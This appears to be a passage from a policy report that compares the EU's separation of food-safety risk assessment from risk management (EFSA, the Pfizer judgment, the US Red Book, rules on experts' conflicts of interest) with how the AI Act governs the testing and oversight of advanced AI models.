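Farmers used to add small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998 Denmark banned this use. Its scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people, who might one day need related antibiotics. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, one of the committees it had moved the year before. The committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and wanted figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee replied that the study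 added nothing new.

In December 1998 the Council, on the Commission's proposal, withdrew the authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as a precaution. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued the Council, arguing among other things that the ban contradicted the committee's conclusions. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, dismissed the case on 11 September 2002 (Times Higher Education, 2002).

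The judgment, *Pfizer* (case T-13/99), leaves the final decision to politicians but requires them to justify departing from scientific advice. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the reasoning. The committee was only an advisory body, so the institutions could depart from its opinion. Its members had scientific legitimacy, but the court held that this is "not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". An institution that disregards a scientific opinion must explain why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion".

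The court also ruled that the institutions could take precautionary measures without proving that the risk was real, and without waiting for more research or for patients to fall ill. But they could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. They first needed as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, from experts whose advice was excellent, independent and transparent. A discussion of the rat study among member states' officials did not count as such an assessment, because the officials were not independent scientists and did not publish their analysis.

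The court applied these conditions leniently. The institutions should normally have obtained a proper opinion on the rat study, and the committee's brief reply was not one. The court excused them because they already knew enough about the subject to assess the study. In *Alpharma*, decided the same day, it upheld the ban on another of the four antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, although the Commission had not asked the committee about that drug. Opinions on the other antibiotics and reports from national and international bodies were enough. Segnana approves of this approach because, when science cannot settle whether a risk exists, politicians should decide whether society should accept it.

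Others think the courts have since become too lenient. The Regulatory Review's *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (2011) argues that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, repeated the *Pfizer* conditions in *Gowan*, a later judgment about a pesticide, but did not check whether the Commission had met them. It also argues that the Court examined only superficially evidence that policymakers rather than risk assessors had gathered. If that is right, whether the Commission meets its duty to give scientific reasons depends more on its own discipline than on the judges.

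In many AI cases, the Commission would have no scientific opinion to respond to. But a provider could use *Pfizer* to argue that the Commission needs an independent scientific assessment before it restricts a model as a precaution. No EU court has had to decide this yet.

### The Commission's verdict in 2018

The Commission's 2018 evaluation of the General Food Law, the first since the law's adoption, found the law broadly fit for purpose. The people and organisations consulted said that the separation of assessment from management generally works well at EU level. The Commission said that it had departed from EFSA's opinions in very few cases and had explained each departure in the preamble to its decision. It also described EFSA as generally independent, with one of the most advanced systems for protecting that independence.

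EFSA grew from 63 employees in 2003 to 434 in 2015, and by the time of the evaluation it had delivered about 4,500 scientific opinions. It also showed that a separate agency can work quickly in an emergency. The Commission made 13 urgent requests between 2006 and 2013. EFSA took an average of two or three days for simple requests and 8 to 14 days for more complex ones, although one took 46 days.

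The evaluation also found weaknesses. EFSA had difficulty recruiting experts for some panels because the work is time-consuming, pays modestly and does little for a scientist's career. In one selection round, it rejected 34 well-qualified candidates because of its independence rules. Experts from just six countries made up 69% of its scientific committee and panels. Campaign groups objected that EFSA relied on companies' own studies, many of them partly confidential, and the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate had made this a political problem. The Commission also thought the authorities explained risks and decisions poorly to the public.

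The Commission's favourable evaluation is good evidence that the people who work with the separation want to keep it, but weak evidence that the separation made food safer. The Commission had an interest in the result because it is the main risk manager in the system it was judging. Its consultants surveyed national authorities, of which 25 replied, and stakeholder associations, of which 67 gave complete replies. Only 14 of those 67 were consumer groups or other non-governmental organisations. There was little data from before 2002 for comparison. According to the evaluation, BSE has almost disappeared and salmonella infections in people have fallen. But the EU also tightened its rules on feed, hygiene and inspections in those years, and the Commission acknowledges that it is hard to tell which effects came from the General Food Law.

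El Gemayel (2024), in *The Role of Risk Analysis in EU Food Governance*, reads the 2018 evaluation as finding that strong links between assessment and management cause two fundamental shortcomings, in independence and in transparency. This is harsher than the evaluation, which says that the separation has improved over time and treats independence and transparency mostly as problems of perception. El Gemayel's own criticism is that EFSA's work is now fairly open to inspection, but the "other factors" come in at the management stage, where powerful companies and politicians have more influence and the public sees less. El Gemayel concedes that there is little solid evidence of how far industry takes part in these decisions. Still, the 2018 evaluation found that many stakeholders thought the Commission had ignored the risk analysis when it had in fact weighed other factors as well, a misunderstanding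 that a clearer account of those factors would have helped prevent.

### When scientific bodies disagree

Separation creates a further difficulty because independent scientific bodies can contradict each other. In 1999 the EU allowed British beef exports to resume after the Commission's scientists judged the conditions safe. France followed the advice of its new national food safety agency and kept its own ban. The Commission sued, and in 2001 the Court of Justice ruled against France. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation*, a legal study of the case, treats it as a conflict between national and European scientific authorities.

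Such conflicts have been rare since EFSA began work. The 2018 evaluation counted 11 conflicts involving EFSA's opinions. EFSA and the national bodies resolved seven of them in their joint forum, and two of the other four concerned bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. But a single public disagreement can do a lot of damage, because each side in a political dispute can then choose the scientists it prefers.

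The Commission's "one substance, one assessment" policy aims to stop different EU bodies from assessing the same chemical separately and reaching different conclusions. An amendment to the General Food Law, adopted in November 2025, moves towards this aim by requiring EFSA to look out for possible disagreements with other scientific bodies, share its data with them and try to resolve the differences. If they cannot agree, the two bodies must publish a joint report explaining where and why they differ, including any differences in method. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard such as causing cancer, the Commission may ask ECHA to prepare a proposal for the substance's official classification.

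The amendment does not give EFSA the power to overrule a national agency or require the two bodies to agree. If they still disagree, the risk managers have to decide with both opinions in front of them.

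## Can scientific findings be kept apart from policy judgements?

Giving risk assessment and risk management to different bodies works best if scientists can finish an assessment without making choices that belong to decision-makers. A committee of American experts concluded, twenty years before EFSA started work, that scientists can't entirely avoid making such choices.

### The Red Book

By the early 1980s, scientists, companies and campaign groups were criticising how US agencies assessed the cancer risks of chemicals. Congress asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, whether the agencies should separate risk assessment from regulatory decisions, and whether one organisation could do all the assessments. The council's committee replied in 1983 with a report that became known as the Red Book. The four steps of risk assessment in EU food law closely match the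 ones in that report.

In its recommendations, which the National Academies have put online, the committee said agencies should keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing what to do about it. But it advised against a congressional bill's proposal to move assessment into a separate organisation. Assessors need to know which measures officials are considering so that they can calculate how each would change people's exposure. Officials need to hear directly from assessors how uncertain the evidence is. A separate body might also deliver its assessments too late or in a form officials could not use.

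The National Academies committee had surveyed how the agencies were organised and found "no clear evidence" that policy influenced the science less where the two staffs were further apart. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because the committee had few separated agencies to compare with the rest. Most agencies, it noted, had made little effort to separate the two staffs.

The committee proposed a cheaper alternative. Before each important decision, including a decision not to regulate, the agency would publish a detailed written assessment that distinguished its scientific basis from its policy basis. Independent outside scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced any plans, because agencies listen less once they have publicly committed themselves. The agency could reject the review but would have to discuss any important criticism. In an emergency, it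 could act first and get the review afterwards. The AI Act requires neither the written assessment nor the outside review.

### Where policy enters an assessment

The committee's more lasting contribution was to list the points at which an assessor has to choose between scientifically defensible methods. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the Red Book's first chapter, lists 25 such points for hazard identification and 13 for working out how the harm depends on the dose. One is whether to count benign tumours in laboratory animals, some of which would have become malignant. An assessor who counts them all will find more chemicals dangerous than one who leaves them out.

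The choice with the largest effect is often how to estimate risk at low doses. Regulators care about cancer risks of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, but no experiment can measure risks that small. Even the largest animal study at the time, with 24,000 animals, was designed only to find the dose that raises the number of tumours by 1%. Assessors therefore test high doses and use a mathematical model to estimate what happens at lower ones. Several models may fit the same data about equally well but give different estimates at the doses people encounter. For one nitrosamine, a type of chemical that can cause cancer, researchers used three models to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest was 90 times the lowest.

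Biologists can rule out some models as implausible, but often not all of them. If an assessor then picks the lowest figure to be on the safe side, that is a policy choice, even if no politician was involved. The range can be far wider than 90-fold. Erik Millstone, a British researcher on science policy, cites estimates for the sweetener saccharin that ran from 0.22 to 1,144,000 extra cases of cancer in the United States, at an intake of about 70 mg per person a day (Millstone 2025, slides).

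### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers also have a more general objection to separating science from policy, called the argument from inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

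Suppose officials must decide whether to keep an AI model off the market, and the probability that it would cause serious harm is p. Society loses C1 if they restrict a harmless model and C2 if they allow a harmful one. Assuming that restriction would prevent the harm entirely, the average loss is (1 − p) × C1 if they restrict the model and p × C2 if they allow it. Restricting it therefore leads to a smaller average loss whenever p is greater than C1/(C1 + C2).

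If a needless restriction counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 9, officials should restrict a model when the probability of harm is above 10%. If a missed harm counts as 99, that threshold falls to 1%. When scientists put the probability at 5%, restricting the model has an expected loss of 0.95 in both cases. Allowing it has an expected loss of 0.45 in the first case and 4.95 in the second, so officials should allow it in the first and restrict it in the second. A scientist who reports only that the model is "safe" or "dangerous" has therefore made an unstated judgement about how much worse a missed harm is than a needless restriction.

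The scientist could report the 5% and leave the threshold to the officials. Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 5% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 5%, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. This is true but proves less than he wanted. A scientist can give a range and describe how uncertain it is, and the judgement that remains is much smaller than deciding whether a product is safe. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, also thinks that philosophers have put too much trust in the argument. According to Henschen, its defenders, notably Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, have refuted neither Richard Jeffrey's objection that a scientist's real task is to assign probabilities nor Isaac Levi's objection that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding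 what to do.

Assessors often make value judgements themselves, though in principle a careful scientist could leave most of them to someone else. EFSA's conclusion on caffeine, for example, gave a safe daily amount rather than a probability of harm, so it already included a decision about how much evidence is enough. In 2009 another committee of the National Academies found a similar problem at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For harms other than cancer, the EPA usually set a dose below which it expected no appreciable risk, without estimating the risk above or below that dose. The committee wanted such doses to come with an estimate of how many people would still face more than an acceptable risk, so that officials could compare their options.

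Even a reported probability can depend on hidden choices. If one defensible risk model gives 5% and another gives 0.5%, the assessor's choice of model can matter as much as the official's choice of threshold.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Decision-makers can address part of this problem through the risk-assessment policy, which under Codex Alimentarius they should set in advance, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties. For instance, they could tell assessors to use the most cautious model that biology does not rule out, and to report the range of results from the other models. The Red Book already used the term "risk assessment policy" in 1983, for the choices that assessors make within an assessment.

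Setting the policy early also guards against a kind of manipulation that the Red Book committee described. An agency may count benign tumours for every chemical as a precaution, but if it counts them only for the chemicals it already wants to ban, it is skewing the result to justify the ban.

Millstone, Patrick van Zwanenberg and colleagues built on this idea in the Joint Research Centre's *Science in Trade Disputes Related to Potential Risks* (2004), which describes three general models of how science relates to policy. In the "technocratic" model, science alone determines policy. In the "decisionist" model, which they equate with the Red Book, scientists first assess the risk without outside influence, and officials then add social and economic considerations. In the "transparent" model, which the researchers favour, policy judgements also come before the science, because someone has to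 decide which harms count and how to treat uncertainty.

They tested the models on transatlantic disputes over genetically modified (GM) maize, hormones in beef, and a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Officials on each side tended to accuse the other of bad science. A representative of the US biotechnology industry told them that "science rules regulation" in the United States. A British scientific adviser replied "you must be joking" when they asked whether US policy on beef hormones was free of politics.

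The researchers found that the two sides were often answering different questions. US assessments of GM crops with a built-in insecticide focused on the risk that insects would become resistant to it. Some European expert groups did not consider resistance a problem, because farmers could go back to chemical pesticides. More data on resistance would not have resolved that disagreement, since the two sides differed over whether losing the insecticide counts as a harm.

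The Red Book's committee found many policy choices inside risk assessment, so calling the book decisionist is a little unfair. El Gemayel applies the label to EU food law, where it fits better, although the Commission's questions also influence EFSA's assessments. ECHA has a separate committee for costs and benefits, but its risk committee's opinions still contain value choices.

*Risk-assessment policies*, a comparison of Codex, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Argentina, concluded that the only realistic choice is between an explicit risk-assessment policy and a hidden one.

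But an explicit policy is hard to complete and keep up to date, as the EPA's experience shows. The EPA followed the Red Book's advice and adopted standard assumptions, or defaults, for cases where data are missing. The 2009 committee found that other defaults remained unwritten. For example, when assessors examined a polluted site, they often left out chemicals that nobody had studied properly, which in effect treated those chemicals as harmless. The written defaults caused long arguments over whether new data were good enough to replace them. These arguments contributed to delays, and some major assessments took more than ten years. The assessment of the solvent trichloroethylene began in the 1980s, and in 2009 the committee did not expect it to be final until 2010.

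Managers may also ask the wrong question, which good methods cannot fix. *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, the first chapter of a 1996 National Academies report, says that "too strict a separation" between the two tasks had led agencies to produce assessments that did not address people's concerns. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials commissioned several studies of the risks from a hazardous waste incinerator. But some residents feared that by the time the test burns were finished, the owners would have invested so much that the government could no longer refuse permission, whatever the tests showed.

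Under the 1996 proposal, officials, scientists and the people affected would talk throughout the process and revise the question as they learned more. Millstone (2022), in *Technology Assessment Policies*, objects that such circular models give officials even less guidance than the old linear ones, because they have no obvious starting point. The 2009 committee's compromise seems the most workable. Officials and affected groups help frame the question and list the options, and the scientists then assess the risk under their own standards, without pressure to favour any option. A separate agency can work this way, and so can two units of one office if the managers respect the boundary.

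### Value choices in testing an AI model

AI testers must also decide how much evidence is enough. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at its simulated attack on a company network. If another model failed all ten, that would not show it is harmless, because a model that succeeds in 26% of attempts would still fail ten in a row about one time in 20. By the same calculation, a model that failed 100 in a row could still have a success rate of about 3%. Statisticians can work out these figures, but whether 10 or 100 attempts are enough depends on what the extra testing costs and how much damage a missed danger could do.

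Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, since they can often get more out of a model by giving it better tools, more time or more computing power. How much effort a test needs depends largely on whether the EU should guard against amateurs, organised gangs or hostile states. That is a policy question, although what a criminal gang could afford is a factual one.

| Choice | Scientific part | Policy part | Who makes it now |
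|---|---|---|---|
| Which models need close scrutiny | How well computing power predicts dangerous abilities | How many dangerous models the EU can accept missing | The AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Which risks to test for | What harm the model could plausibly do | Which harms matter most | The code of practice names four, and the provider identifies any others |
| How hard to push the model | What real attackers could get out of it | Which attackers to guard against | Mainly the testers |
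| How many attempts to make | How likely each number is to mislead | Which mistake is worse | Mainly the testers |
| How much risk to accept | How large the risk is | Whether the benefits justify it | The provider, under the code, before the AI Office reviews it |

The first two choices are explicit in the law and the code of practice, although both can be disputed. Vanschoren proposes reserving the most expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that will be used in high-risk fields. This would save money, but Vanschoren warns that a less capable model may still be able to help with cyberattacks. According to the study, the EU may hold back innovation and burden small companies if it includes too many models in its classification, and it leaves serious dangers unaddressed if it includes too few. These two harms are C1 and C2 from the example above. The study does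 not put figures on them, and choosing between them is not a scientific matter.

The last choice in the table is the most political. A provider loses sales if it holds back a harmless model, but other people suffer most of the damage if it releases a harmful one. Suppose a needless restriction causes a loss of 1 and a missed harm causes a loss of 99. Society would then want a model held back if the probability of harm is above 1%. If the provider bears all of the first loss but only 9 of the 99, its own threshold is 10%, so it would release a model with a 5% probability of harm. Fines and damage to its reputation bring its threshold closer to society's, and the AI Office can still object. But if the AI Office has not said in advance how much risk is too much, it will have to argue about the principle and the individual model at the same time.

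The Commission could publish a risk-assessment policy for AI models without creating a new agency, though it would be harder to write than one for chemicals. According to the editors of the Joint Research Centre series that includes Vanschoren's study, there was no clear scientific consensus yet on many of these questions. Testing methods also change within months, so detailed rules about tools or numbers of attempts would soon be out of date. Decisions about which attackers to guard against and which mistake is worse should last longer. If the Commission does not make these decisions, the testers will have to, whether they work for the AI Office or a separate agency.

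## Did separation protect the agencies from industry and political influence?

Assessors cannot avoid some value choices, so their ties to other employers and funders can influence their assessments. A toxicologist who hopes for a grant from a pesticide maker may sincerely find a borderline study reassuring. Separation keeps that toxicologist out of the final decision on the pesticide but does not remove the conflict of interest from the assessment.

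### Four separate agencies under audit

In 2011 the European Parliament asked the European Court of Auditors to examine how EU agencies handled conflicts of interest. The Court's *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012) covers EFSA, ECHA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The auditors concluded that none of the four managed conflicts adequately.

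All four were separate agencies, but their conflict-of-interest rules differed widely. EFSA and the EMA had the most advanced rules, while EASA did not regularly collect declarations of interest. ECHA collected them from its staff, but it had kept the ones the auditors examined in sealed envelopes, and nobody had assessed them. From these declarations, the auditors learned that one senior official rented out a flat to a company with many applications at ECHA, and that another senior official's unit handled many applications from the official's former employer.

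ECHA also had little say over who sat on its expert committees, because member states nominate the candidates. In September 2011 it began requiring candidates for both committees to declare their interests before appointment, but it still had not defined which interests were incompatible with the role. The auditors' findings describe ECHA as of October 2011, when they finished their fieldwork.

EFSA had better rules but sometimes applied them leniently. Most members of one of its scientific bodies had promoted a concept in publications and workshops before that body assessed it. In another case, two experts advised a private organisation while they reviewed the same concept for EFSA. EFSA saw no conflict of interest in either case.

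The auditors examined procedures and did not investigate whether any tie had changed a scientific opinion. Their report is good evidence that the agencies were vulnerable to capture by companies, but not that it had happened.

### How many EFSA experts had industry ties?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, has estimated the share of EFSA experts with links to regulated industries. *More than half of experts at the EU food safety authority* (2013) put it at almost 60%, which was 122 of 209 experts according to the Food Packaging Forum. *Recruitment Errors* (2017) put it at 46% of 211 experts.

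The 2017 count included direct and indirect ties from the previous five years. Experts had a direct tie if they owned shares in a regulated company, or if one had paid them or their research team. They had an indirect tie if they held a position in an organisation that received more than 20% of its funding from regulated companies. Of the experts, 26.5% had direct ties, 30.3% had indirect ties and 10.9% had both. About 19% were therefore counted only because of a position in such an organisation. Readers who consider these positions harmless would put the share of experts with ties at about one in four instead of nearly one in two.

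EFSA made roughly this objection. According to NutraIngredients' *EFSA defends independence as new data shows 46% of experts have conflicts* (2017), a spokesperson complained that the campaigners wanted to exclude people who worked at well-respected scientific institutes. This is a reasonable reply for the 19%, but it does not answer the finding about direct ties. EFSA also objected that the campaigners treated just attending an industry-sponsored event as a reason to ban an expert. The campaigners did criticise such attendance, but their published definition of a financial conflict did not include it.

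The improvement between the two counts is uncertain because the group used a simpler method in 2017, could not classify a growing number of cases, and relied both times on the experts' own declarations. The group stressed that a financial tie does not show a lack of integrity. It cited research which found that such ties affect scientists' conclusions, but its counts do not measure that effect at EFSA.

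### Capture through methods and data

Companies can also influence an assessor who has never taken their money. Corporate Europe Observatory draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. One reason is that regulators need information only the companies have. EFSA, for instance, relies heavily on industry-funded studies.

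Industry can also influence assessments through the methods assessors use. If companies pay for workshops on how to estimate safe doses, the specialists who attend may come to regard the resulting method as normal. An assessor with no industry ties may later apply it in good faith and reach the answer the companies hoped for. The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a body funded mainly by industry, works on such methods. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, one member of the EFSA committee that sets methods for all its panels also sat on ILSI's board until April 2012. That year EFSA asked its experts to stop taking part in ILSI's activities.

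Professional background matters too. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, published a check of a newly appointed EFSA panel on such crops. The check found that almost half of the panel's 16 members were involved in developing genetically engineered plants, and five had applied for patents on them. People who develop these plants understand them well, but they are less likely than most scientists to consider the whole approach too risky.

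Conflict-of-interest rules mostly don't address this problem, and neither does separation. Corporate Europe Observatory left intellectual ties out of its count and suggested balancing them by appointing people with different views. The same problem could arise with AI models. If the AI Office adopted a provider's test for dangerous capabilities as its standard, every tester who used it would adopt the provider's idea of what counts as dangerous.

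### Pressure from Parliament and the Ombudsman

Every year the European Parliament votes on whether to approve each EU agency's spending, a procedure called the discharge. It postponed approval of EFSA's and the EMA's 2010 accounts, partly because it was dissatisfied with how the two agencies managed conflicts of interest. From 2014 it repeatedly asked EFSA to make experts wait two years after a financial tie to a regulated company ends before they could join a panel. It did so again in April 2017, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

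In 2008, an employee left EFSA for a company in its field. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, found in draft recommendations in 2011 that EFSA had not followed the relevant procedures or assessed the conflict of interest thoroughly enough. The Ombudsman also wanted EFSA to make clear that negotiating such a job while still working at EFSA could itself be a conflict.

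EFSA adopted a two-year cooling-off period in June 2017. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *New EFSA independence policy likely rejects most Parliament demands* (2017), the draft had exempted research funding until EFSA's management board intervened. The cooling-off period covers only ties in the panel's own field, but Parliament wanted it to cover every company whose products EFSA assesses. A scientist who advised a sweetener maker last year could still join the panel on plant health.

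Parliament had this leverage because EFSA has its own accounts. The AI Office's spending is part of the Commission's, so Parliament would have to delay approving the Commission's accounts to put the same pressure on the office.

Economisti Associati, the consultants who evaluated the 2017 policy for EFSA, thought it had worked. Their *Ex post evaluation of the Policy on Independence*, which covers 2018 to 2022, says that EFSA no longer faced the frequent and severe criticism over conflicts of interest that it once had. Many of the people they consulted worked for or with EFSA, so their verdict is somewhat friendly. They were less impressed by EFSA's checks for undeclared interests. EFSA compared a sample of declarations with other documents, such as the experts' CVs, and found six serious omissions in five years. This check would probably miss an interest that an expert had left out of both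 the declaration and the other documents.

### The AI panel's rules compared with EFSA's

EFSA's management board adopted a new policy in June 2024, which would take effect once the executive director signed the detailed rules. The European Commission set the rules for the AI Office's scientific panel in its 2025 regulation on the panel and its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025).

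| | EFSA's experts | AI scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Current job in the industry | Banned for any company that EFSA's work affects | Banned for any AI provider |
| Current consultancy | Banned in the group's field | Banned for any AI provider if it could affect the expert's independence |
| Shares | Banned whatever the amount, except in funds the expert does not control | Experts declare holdings above €10,000 or 5% of the votes |
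| Past jobs and consultancies | Two-year wait in the group's field | Experts declare the past five years, with no waiting period |
| Private research funding | At most 25% of the team's relevant research budget | Experts declare the past five years, with no limit |
| Family interests | Experts declare those of partners and dependent relatives | Experts declare those of spouses, children and parents |
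| Who judges conflicts | EFSA | The Commission, including the AI Office |
| Exceptions | Rare waivers for working groups, but not as chair or rapporteur | The Commission can limit an expert's tasks or votes instead of refusing the appointment |

Both bodies publish their experts' declarations of interests. The AI panel's form is broader than EFSA's rules in some respects. For instance, it covers experts' parents, and it includes money that went to an expert's research institution as well as to the expert.

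The largest gap is the lack of a waiting period. The call requires candidates to be independent of providers when they apply and throughout their term. Someone who left an AI company the day before the September 2025 deadline could have joined the panel in June 2026, less than nine months later. EFSA would have made an expert in the same position wait until September 2027. The AI panel's rules of procedure could add a waiting period. The regulation requires the Commission to publish these rules, but its page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention any.

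The wording on contracts is also open to interpretation. The call bans experts from having any contractual relationship with a provider, while the regulation bans only one "which could affect their independence". The regulation's narrower ban makes sense, because a ban on all contracts might disqualify an expert for subscribing to a chatbot. But somebody has to decide whether a small research contract or a paid test of a model could affect an expert's independence.

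The Commission's AI Office helps to run the secretariat that identifies and manages the scientific panel's conflicts of interest, and the Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet the independence rules. EFSA also judges its own experts, but the AI Office prepares the enforcement decisions too, so it could have a reason to overlook the ties of experts who agree with it and take critics' ties more seriously. There is no evidence that it has done so. But the Commission's control of appointments mattered in one case in the 2012 audit. The EMA had concluded that a member of one of its scientific committees could not stay because of a conflict of interest, but the member kept attending and the Commission reappointed that person for another three years.

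### Would stricter rules exclude the best experts?

Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, argues in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that strict rules on industry ties could deprive the panel of expertise. The best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. Zenner thinks these ties need not matter if enough members have none and the panel as a whole is impartial.

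The pool of experts is also small for reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest. The Commission must appoint at least one expert from each EU and associated country with a suitable applicant, and no more than three from any one of them. Hundreds of people applied, but few researchers anywhere have tested the most capable models. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, reported that ten of the panel's 60 members belong to it.

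EFSA's experience supports part of Zenner's objection. According to Economisti Associati, the waiting period reduced the number of eligible experts, and EFSA found it increasingly hard to recruit in fields where companies drive innovation. AI is one of those fields. But EFSA rarely had to make exceptions to its rules, since waivers made up only about 0.2% of the declarations it screened in 2022.

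The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes the opposite view in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the Commission. ICCL argues that AI companies have spent years buying influence in universities, so the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest on the panel instead of trying to manage them. It expects no shortage of independent candidates because European governments already fund excellent academics. This seems optimistic for specialists in testing frontier models, though less so for experts in public health or fundamental rights.

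The letter's legal argument is stronger. In March 2024 the drug company D&A Pharma won a case at the EU's Court of Justice over a lack of objective impartiality. An AI provider could likewise challenge a decision if an expert who contributed to it had ties to a competitor. Loose conflict-of-interest rules can therefore help the companies the Commission is trying to regulate.

Researchers can contribute without voting, which removes much of the reason for the dispute. The European Medicines Agency lets experts with serious conflicts act as "expert witnesses", who may only provide information and answer questions. The AI panel could use its hearings in the same way. Three members can ask the chair to request a hearing, where an engineer from a model provider could explain how a safeguard works without helping to write the panel's opinion.

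Ties to funders are harder to deal with. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. The EU panel's ban on jobs and contracts with providers would not cover such ties, because a donor is not a provider. An expert would have to declare research support from a donor with an interest in AI, and the Commission would then judge whether it mattered.

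### Political pressure on the scientists

Much less is known about political influence on EFSA and ECHA. The auditors examined private interests, so their report does not show whether the Commission pressured either agency. Economisti Associati noted that EFSA's 2017 policy did not explicitly mention political pressure or national interests. Some of the people it consulted thought the risk of such influence was growing, because EFSA was giving more work to national institutes that might follow their governments' agendas.

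The Commission says it has rarely departed from EFSA's opinions. This could be because it respects the science, or because EFSA avoids opinions the Commission would dislike. Open disagreements are more informative. When the Commission refused the health claim for glucose tablets, for instance, EFSA's favourable opinion stayed public. Separation cannot prevent political pressure on a decision, but it makes it easier to distinguish the scientific assessment from the political decision.

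Outsiders can less easily see the reasons for a decision when the Commission both assesses a risk and decides what to do about it. If officials decide not to restrict an AI model, outsiders may not know whether the testers found little risk or the managers feared a trade dispute.

### Trade pressure on the Commission

The second possibility is realistic. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes US pressure on the Commission to enforce its digital rules less strictly against American companies. The United States has openly demanded concessions on these rules in return for lower steel tariffs. The Commission has given way to American threats before. It suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 and dropped sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services in 2024.

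These cases concerned new rules rather than the enforcement of existing ones. As of March 2026, Bruegel had found no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital laws wrongly, and the Commission had taken decisions against Apple, Meta and X. But an investigation that was never opened would leave little evidence. Bruegel also warns that the Commission could punish foreign companies too harshly in order to help European ones. The AI Act's idea of systemic risk is vague enough that the Commission could use it to justify being either too lenient or too harsh.

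Bruegel uses a simple game to show why threatening a trade war can deter enforcement. In a version with invented numbers, the EU gains 2 by enforcing a rule and an American company loses 1. In a trade war, the EU would lose 5 and the United States 3. If the Commission believes that enforcement will start a trade war, it holds back, because enforcing would leave the EU with a net loss of 3. An independent enforcer that ignored trade would enforce anyway. The United States would then lose 4 by retaliating instead of 1 by accepting the decision, so it would have less reason to make the threat.

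This is an argument for independent enforcement, because a scientific agency without enforcement powers would leave the Commission facing the same threat, although a published finding of serious risk would make it more embarrassing for the Commission to give in. The enforcer's independence must also be real. Bruegel cites studies in which independence improved enforcement by competition authorities, but not where governments kept control in practice. However, Bruegel did not recommend moving AI Act enforcement to an agency for now.

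The AI Office has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, so American pressure has not stopped it from starting to enforce the Act. The Commission will face a harder test when it decides whether to fine an American company or restrict its model.

The Commission has also been willing to take advice from industry. In June 2026 it chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise it on industrial uses of AI (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment because of Siemens's stake in the AI market (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). An adviser on industrial policy does not assess models for the AI Office, so the appointment is weak evidence about enforcement. But it does suggest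 that the Commission accepts industry ties in its own advisers that would keep a scientist off an EFSA panel.

### Which protections need a separate agency?

Waiting periods, bans on shares and limits on private research funding do not depend on separating risk assessment from risk management. The 2012 audit found that some separate agencies had advanced rules, some had poor rules and some had almost none. The Commission excludes applicants from its expert panels on medical devices if they have industry interests that could affect their independence, according to the European Commission's *Expertise, eligibility and application*. The EU's staff regulations also require employees of both the Commission and its agencies to report any new job they take within two years of leaving.

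EFSA's separate status gave Parliament its leverage over the budget and let a board on which the Commission has only two seats choose the experts. It also means that the people who write an opinion do not answer to the officials who must act on it. Conflict-of-interest rules cannot replace these protections, because a scientist with no industry ties can still face pressure from a superior who fears a trade war.

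The current AI experts' terms end in 2028, and the Commission could write EFSA's waiting period and ban on owning shares into its next call for experts. But it would still choose the experts and judge their conflicts of interest itself.

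## Did separation make decisions more cautious, or slower?

Decision-makers who must wait for a separate agency's opinion have a respectable reason to delay. If the opinion contains a scientific warning, they then find it awkward to ignore. Separation could therefore make the EU slower, more cautious or both. Long disputes over a plastics chemical, a white pigment and a group of insecticides offer evidence of both effects.

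### Who may act before the science is settled

Only risk managers may use Article 7 of the General Food Law, which allows provisional measures against a possible harm to health while the science is uncertain. At EU level, the risk manager is usually the Commission, acting after a vote by the member states. EFSA can report that the evidence is uncertain, but it cannot order anyone to act.

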